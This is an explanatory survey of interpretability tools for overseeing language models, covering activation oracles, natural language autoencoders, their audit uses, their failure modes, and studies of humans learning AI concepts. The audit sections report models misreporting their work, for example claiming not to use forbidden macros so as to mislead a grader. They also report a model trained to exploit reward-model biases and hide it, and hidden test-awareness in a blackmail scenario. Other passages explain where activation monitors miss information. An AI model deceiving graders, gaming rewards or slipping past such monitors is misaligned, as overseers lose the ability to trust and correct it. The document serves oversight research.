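An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of four models. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation a at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

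new a = a + ‖a‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions, such as the tone the model had been told to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

In all these examples, the answer was in the text or could be inferred from it, so an oracle might learn only to recover the text. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the open models got more than 80% right.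 The oracles therefore recovered some information that wasn't in the text, but only a small part of what the models had learned.

They did better with the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets, finding the secret word in the game of Taboo 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

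Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. An overseer also has to know what to ask, and the question itself can give the oracle something to guess from. If we ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%.

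### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Its two networks, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and estimates the original activation. If the estimate is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

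If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate, training minimizes the loss:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to a length of 1 and report the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so this is the same measure as the R-squared of a map between models.

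Language models aren't trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so when training started from plain copies of the model, the first descriptions were nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both networks a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the activation at each cut, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce Opus's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the answer. This training alone explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. The descriptions the NLA first learned from were one model's guesses about another, based only on the text.

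The main training then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor estimate the activation from each description, and give the description a reward that is higher when the error is smaller.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with high rewards become more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier style.
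5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its estimates from the same descriptions move closer to the real activations.

For example, if three descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. Each doubling of training steps added roughly the same amount to the variance explained, which ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Training rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor, not for being true, although Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text.

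### Editing a description to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should let us change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as its rhyme.

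They edited the description by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them became a steering direction:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

A larger α gives a stronger push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the model's activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a direction, had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

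A direction built from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. The researchers therefore ran another test, in which the edit did not name the answer. They asked Opus for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect.

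This is good evidence that the descriptions can pass the test of use, because the edit changed what the model treated as rewarded and its answer changed to match. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of Opus.

### What descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations that each ended in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

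The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is some of the strongest evidence for NLAs, because their descriptions led to a specific hypothesis that the researchers could check independently.

In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an independent method, which traces how much different features contribute to an output, supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

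In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. In the NLA descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader, though the model's own text never mentioned one.

A model may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects it is being tested, so Anthropic also wanted to know how often Opus suspected this without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this for blackmail. Opus didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning in the example didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

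Nobody can check the descriptions directly against the model's internal states, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how much a situation resembled a test and measured whether the descriptions changed to match. They sampled 50 positions from each reply and counted the reply as test-aware if the description at any of them referred to an evaluation. Two transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, were test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten no reply expressed suspicion of a test. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. When they made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

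The descriptions therefore mention suspicion more often when the model is more suspicious, but we can't take a rate of 20% to mean that the model is 20% confident. They can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own words did. The researchers sampled only a small part of each long reply, but even descriptions taken right next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it.

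The most demanding test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Haiku then learned to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented biases.

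Auditors with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found this described as a known reward model bias in the NLA's output. The NLA did not help auditors find more of the individual biases. It also gave no advantage when auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

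The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models. And because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, its weights already contained the invented study, even though the researchers left the study out of the NLA's training. Denamganaï cites work by Li and colleagues which found that readers often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. This hardly matters for this audit, because both networks had learned about the study, but it means that a true description doesn't prove the activation contained the information.

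### True themes and invented details

NLA descriptions are often wrong about things anyone can check. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to the text's citation of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Another quoted a line of verse that wasn't in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true most often, followed by claims about names, then supposed quotations and other fine details. Most false claims were still related to the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions.

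The reconstructor can help identify false claims, but not reliably. Deleting a true claim from a description generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, as we would expect if false claims carry less information about the activation, but the results for individual claims were noisy. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though the variance explained roughly doubled.

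The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated points rather than details. This is sensible, but they could test it only on claims about the text. We don't know whether repetition is an equally good sign that a claim about the model's intentions is true.

Denamganaï reports that Blank and colleagues examined this problem with questions that require an unstated step. For example, to give the chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26, a model has to work out that the element is iron before it can answer "Fe". NLA descriptions revealed much of this hidden content, but nearly every description also included a claim that the context contradicted. Blank and colleagues concluded that we should have little confidence in the claims we can't check.

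### The same score with the wrong words

A high share of variance explained might seem to guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Denamganaï proves that it doesn't. Suppose that (1, 0) is a model's activation for a real diamond and (0, 1) its activation for a fake one. We take an accurate NLA and swap two of its descriptions:

| Activation | Original description | Swapped description | Rebuilt activation |
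|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | "The diamond is real" | "The diamond is fake" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0, 1) | "The diamond is fake" | "The diamond is real" | (0.1, 0.9) |

If we also adjust the reconstructor for the swap, it rebuilds the same activations as before. The squared error is 0.02 in every case and the variance explained is 0.96, but an overseer who reads the swapped descriptions will believe the opposite of the truth.

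The general proof is just as short. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts. The new verbalizer writes σ(V(h)), and the new reconstructor undoes the relabelling before it reads:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The relabelling therefore doesn't change any score that depends only on the rebuilt activation. But it can completely change what an overseer learns from the descriptions, because the overseer doesn't undo it.

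The proof doesn't show that training will produce such a swap. The warm start gives both networks ordinary English to begin with, and in practice better reconstruction might still go with better descriptions. But experiments suggest that the score alone doesn't keep descriptions meaningful. In some early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text become garbled while the variance explained continued to rise. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave an NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Even in the standard NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

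The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, as agents trained together often do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the information wasn't hidden in the exact wording. But these tests might not expose a consistent swap of meanings, because a paraphrase of "the diamond is fake" keeps the claim that it is fake.

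### Telling a true account from a close rival

An overseer needs descriptions mainly to help decide between competing accounts of what a model is doing. NLA training compares each reconstruction with one activation, so it never tests whether a description rules out any of those accounts. Denamganaï predicted that descriptions would identify their source but would not distinguish true accounts of it from similar false ones.

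The experiment used about 95 real conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and NLAs that others had released for them. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of things such as the topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A monitor's score is the share of altered versions that it ranks below the true account.

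Some rivals look wrong even to a monitor that knows nothing about the conversation. To correct for this, Denamganaï also gave each monitor the evidence from a different conversation and called the result its floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that read the descriptions of Qwen's activations scored 0.615, compared with a floor of 0.563. It therefore gained 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%.

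The table gives the results for Qwen. In the first column of results, the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, and a score of 0.5 is chance. The other columns give the gain against close rivals, with the true account in its original wording and then in a paraphrase:

| Monitor | Finding the right conversation | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
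| Language model reading the NLA's description | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, comparing accounts with the activation | 0.80 | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Probe reading the activation | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The language model that read descriptions gained about 25% for Gemma. The gain was 19% with an activation oracle's text and at most 7% with the logit lens. The oracle was at a disadvantage, because Denamganaï asked it only to describe the text and used it at a layer it hadn't been trained on.

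The NLA's own reconstructor gained something only when the true account kept its original wording, so it seems to have responded to the wording rather than the facts. A private code does not explain the failure, because Gemma's reconstructor gained as much from the descriptions of Qwen's activations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On descriptions of Gemma's activations, Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points over Qwen's with the original wording, so those descriptions probably follow some conventions that only Gemma's reconstructor can use.

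We should expect the full conversation to be the best evidence here. The description depends only on the activation, and the activation depends only on the conversation so far and the model's fixed weights. If Y is a fact that the conversation settles, then:

information in description about Y ≤ information in activation about Y ≤ information in conversation about Y

The near-perfect score for the conversation is also partly due to the test's design, because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the conversation. More importantly, each description covered a single activation from the end of a conversation. The probe did badly on the same activations, so they may not have contained some of the details the NLA left out.

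Other 2026 findings fit this pattern. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple probes classified those activations better than the descriptions did. Anurin found that released NLAs mostly summarize the preceding text and contain many invented quotations. As training continued, the variance explained rose, but the descriptions became no better at revealing behaviours that researchers had planted in the model.

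The loss function may explain this. If a detail accounts for 0.1% of the variance in activations, leaving it out reduces the variance explained from, say, 0.700 to 0.699. Training therefore only weakly rewards mentioning it, even if it is the detail the overseer needs.

### Did the hint cause the answer?

An overseer doesn't need a reader to report facts that are already in the conversation, because the overseer can read the conversation. Readers would be most useful for reporting facts about the model's own processing. To test a reader on such a fact without solving the ELK problem, Denamganaï needed one that an experiment could establish from outside the model.

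The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Suppose a model answers B without help, but switches to D when the prompt includes a hint that a Stanford professor favours D. The hint must have caused the switch. If the hint says the professor favours B and the model still answers B, the hint made no difference. A monitor can't distinguish these cases from the prompts alone, because both contain a hint and neither shows how the model would have answered without it.

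A monitor could still inflate its score by using its own knowledge of the questions. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to a right one. Assuming that every wrong hint had changed the answer gave a gain of 57%. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on cases where every hint was wrong.

The activations contained the relevant information. For general-knowledge questions, a probe ranked a case where the hint had worked above one where it hadn't 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. But no monitor that read the NLA's descriptions gained more than 8%, and none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Replacing them with text from the logit lens or the activation oracle did not help.

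This result is more worrying than the one with rival accounts, because the probe shows that the information was available and the reader left it out. But it comes from one narrow task, and Denamganaï read descriptions only at the position where the model was about to answer. A description from the position of the hint might have mentioned the hint. Asking the oracle directly about the hint might also have worked better, though the oracle might have responded with a confident guess.

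These readers may be unable to express some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The model may be unable to state the phrase, even if other methods can detect it in the activations.

### How developers use readers now

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that new models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An overseer who reads only what a model writes may therefore miss more than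 before.

The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

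The computation that NLAs require limits how widely developers can use them. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a text of 10,000 tokens would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in longer texts, or every token that a model produces in reinforcement learning. A probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

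It is also unclear how often reading a model's internal states reveals something that ordinary questioning would miss. Denamganaï cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. On this benchmark, the best tools that used only a model's text did better than tools that used its internal states, including activation oracles. Some tools that worked well by themselves were less useful to an AI auditor that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

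## Can people learn concepts that only the AI has?

Activation readers, like most translators, describe an AI's concepts in words that people already have. When no existing words fit, the translation loses something, and the overseer may have to learn the concept instead. In the best-known test of whether people can do this, four chess champions studied the choices of the program AlphaZero and then matched its moves more often in new positions. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. Researchers have also taught language models new words, but so far mostly for concepts that people already understand.

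### When no word fits

People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can see the difference and could quickly learn the words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a harder case, in which a language model uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. We might be able to locate the model's representation of that distinction, measure when it is active and see what happens when we change it, yet still be unable to say what it represents.

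Pierucci and colleagues base their formal argument on counting. We could in principle put all finite descriptions into one numbered list, but if activations can vary continuously, no such list could contain every way of sorting them into two groups. Most possible distinctions therefore have no description. The argument doesn't establish which distinctions a trained model uses, and they leave that question to experiments.

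One objection is that a long description can always stand in for a missing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house in full every time we want to mention one. Without the word "house", we also couldn't form words like "houseboat".

A person can show that they have learned a concept without defining it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether the person can predict if the concept is present in new examples. An AI might show someone chess positions that involve one of its concepts, quiz them to find gaps in their understanding, and then ask whether the concept is present in positions they haven't seen.

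### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts of this kind in a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are its activations at step t of a preferred and a rejected continuation, the concept is the direction v that solves:

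minimize the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The first part favours directions that use only a few of the numbers in an activation. A v of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so suppose the left side must exceed the right by at least 1. If z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ is (2, 1) at the first step and (2, −1) at the second, the best v is (0.5, 0). It ignores the second number because using it would help at one step and hurt at the other. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

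Schut and colleagues then removed candidates that they couldn't teach to another AI. For each candidate, they collected positions in which the same direction favoured AlphaZero's choice. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less.

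The last filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for its own games, and did the same for games between grandmasters. They then measured how well each set of directions could reconstruct the concept:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates remained.

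This measures what people know only indirectly, because it depends on which positions arise in human games and how AlphaZero represents them, not on what the players understand. A grandmaster might know a plan that rarely appears in games because opponents prevent it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random and never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

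| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with that mix of gains and losses, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3, so the result is less certain than the reported error suggests.

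In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards.

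The human part of the study had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or after studying solutions to unrelated positions. The gains might therefore have come from practice, or from learning that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for unusual ideas. The AI part of the study did include a comparison group, made up of AI students trained on random positions.

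The grandmasters could apply something they had learned to new positions, but even a real gain wouldn't show that they had formed the same concept as AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues themselves found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

### An experiment with a control group

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 1,155 people and a much simpler problem. Participants made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each link they took. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tended to avoid losses.

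Each group had five generations of players, and each later generation could watch and copy players from the one before. In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had found the best strategy by training on 1,000 networks. The other 15 groups contained only people, and one of their 600 members discovered the strategy.

In nine of the 15 groups that started with programs, people in every later generation used the strategy, although only the second generation could watch the programs. When asked to describe their approach, about 30–50% of people in each later generation of these groups mentioned accepting losses. Almost nobody in the groups without programs did, except in the one where a member had found the strategy. Every network was new to the players, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing moves.

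This is better evidence than the chess study that people can learn from a machine, put what they learned into words and pass it on. But the strategy, "accept early losses", is easy to state in existing words, and people had trouble discovering it, not understanding it. Brinkmann and colleagues expect machine discoveries to spread when they are hard for people to find but easy to learn and clearly better. They give AlphaFold as a counterexample, since it predicts protein structures better than people can but has not so far given people new intuitions about them.

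The need for a clear advantage could be a problem for oversight. Players could see who had the most points, and 87% of those who chose someone to copy picked the top scorer. But an overseer learning an AI's concept of a hidden danger might have no score to show whether they had understood it.

### Coining words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving machine concepts new words, which people could then combine with ordinary language. A new word also reminds us not to assume that the model's concept is the same as the nearest human one. In their method, the new word w gets its own embedding (list of numbers), E_w. The researchers put the word into ordinary prompts and pair each prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. They then choose the embedding that solves:

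minimize over E_w the average of loss(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its behavior doesn't change on prompts without the word.

Two of their three experiments taught a human concept to Gemma. In one, the model had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Teaching it a new word for varied answers raised this chance substantially.

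The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma wrote and rated several responses to each question, and the researchers trained a word, which we can call "good-to-Gemma", on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-rated responses. Gemma rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for an "extremely good-to-Gemma" response and 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not good-to-Gemma" one, although the word had never appeared with "not" in training. In one example, the second request made Gemma refuse to give a recipe for tiramisu. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses, so the word revealed something about the model's standards.

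### Can the model explain its new word?

In the follow-up paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B and asked the model what each word meant. The model had seen examples of each word's effect but no definitions. For a word trained on wrong answers, it replied that such responses are "characterized by a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

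Such an explanation could be a confabulation, so the researchers replaced the new word in a prompt with its explanation and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation:

gap closed = (score with explanation − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

For example, Gemma's responses normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. An explanation that closes 98% of the gap brings the average down to about 2 sentences. The table gives the gap closed for five of the concepts and the average for all seven:

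| Concept | New word | Full explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The full explanations worked almost as well as the words, but a stronger model, Gemini, produced them by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Those answers could show the behaviour, and the researchers suspect that Gemini based its summary on how often Gemma wrote "like" in them rather than on Gemma's description of the word.

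The synonyms show another problem. Each embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. For "like", that word was "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Gemma therefore seems to have described the starting word instead of what training had added. The mistake showed up in plug-in evaluation, where none of the synonyms had much effect.

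But an explanation can pass the test without helping a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word meaning single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. An overseer who relied on it could control the model but would probably misunderstand the concept.

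All seven concepts were also human ones. The closest to a machine concept was an answer that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. With a word for this concept in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers measured how well the word controlled the model, but did not test whether a person could learn to recognize these answers.

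The original method lets a model read a new word but not write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) extends this by also training the numbers that the model uses to produce the word. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a model asked about a new word occasionally made up more words, which would give an overseer more to learn.

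### How alien will AI concepts be?

Optimists expect the gap between human and AI concepts to shrink. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and systems that don't may still find the same structure in the world. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. The theory of natural latents gives a reason to expect shared concepts for things that leave clear traces in several places.

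Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap may have narrowed only while AI was catching up with people. A system that can do things we can't is likely to rely on some concepts we lack. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this from a model that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. This drop doesn't prove that other concepts have replaced the human ones, because the deeper layers may just discard information that they no longer need to choose a move.

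Agreement between AI systems wouldn't settle the dispute either, because two models could share a concept that no person has. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that most methods start from human labels, so these methods are best at finding concepts we already share with a model and reveal little about the rest.

Some concepts that seem alien may only be hard to describe. Press and Golubev (*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 2026) asked language models why Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, preferred one move to another. The models had to give a rule that was true of positions reached after the better move and false of others. Many rules, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", fitted the examples but failed on new positions. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly, and 29.6% when it first built a list of general rules by testing them on 200,000 positions. The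 score was 66% when the researchers used the correct answers to pick the best rule that any of eight models had selected. Using the answers inflates that figure, but the result suggests that familiar chess ideas can explain many of the engine's preferences if someone finds the right ones.

The AlphaZero study suggests the same. Schut and colleagues found that the program's concepts often combined known ideas in ways that went against human principles, for example by giving less weight to the value of the pieces. But they had discarded every candidate concept that they couldn't teach to another AI, so their method could only have found learnable ones. They also chose some of the best players in the world as students because they expected others to struggle. We therefore don't know how many of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible for people to learn, or how many a typical overseer could learn.

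An overseer who can't learn a concept could still monitor it. If changing a representation consistently leads to harmful actions, the overseer can treat the representation's activity as a warning without knowing what it means. This works only for effects that the overseer has already seen and can recognize as harmful.
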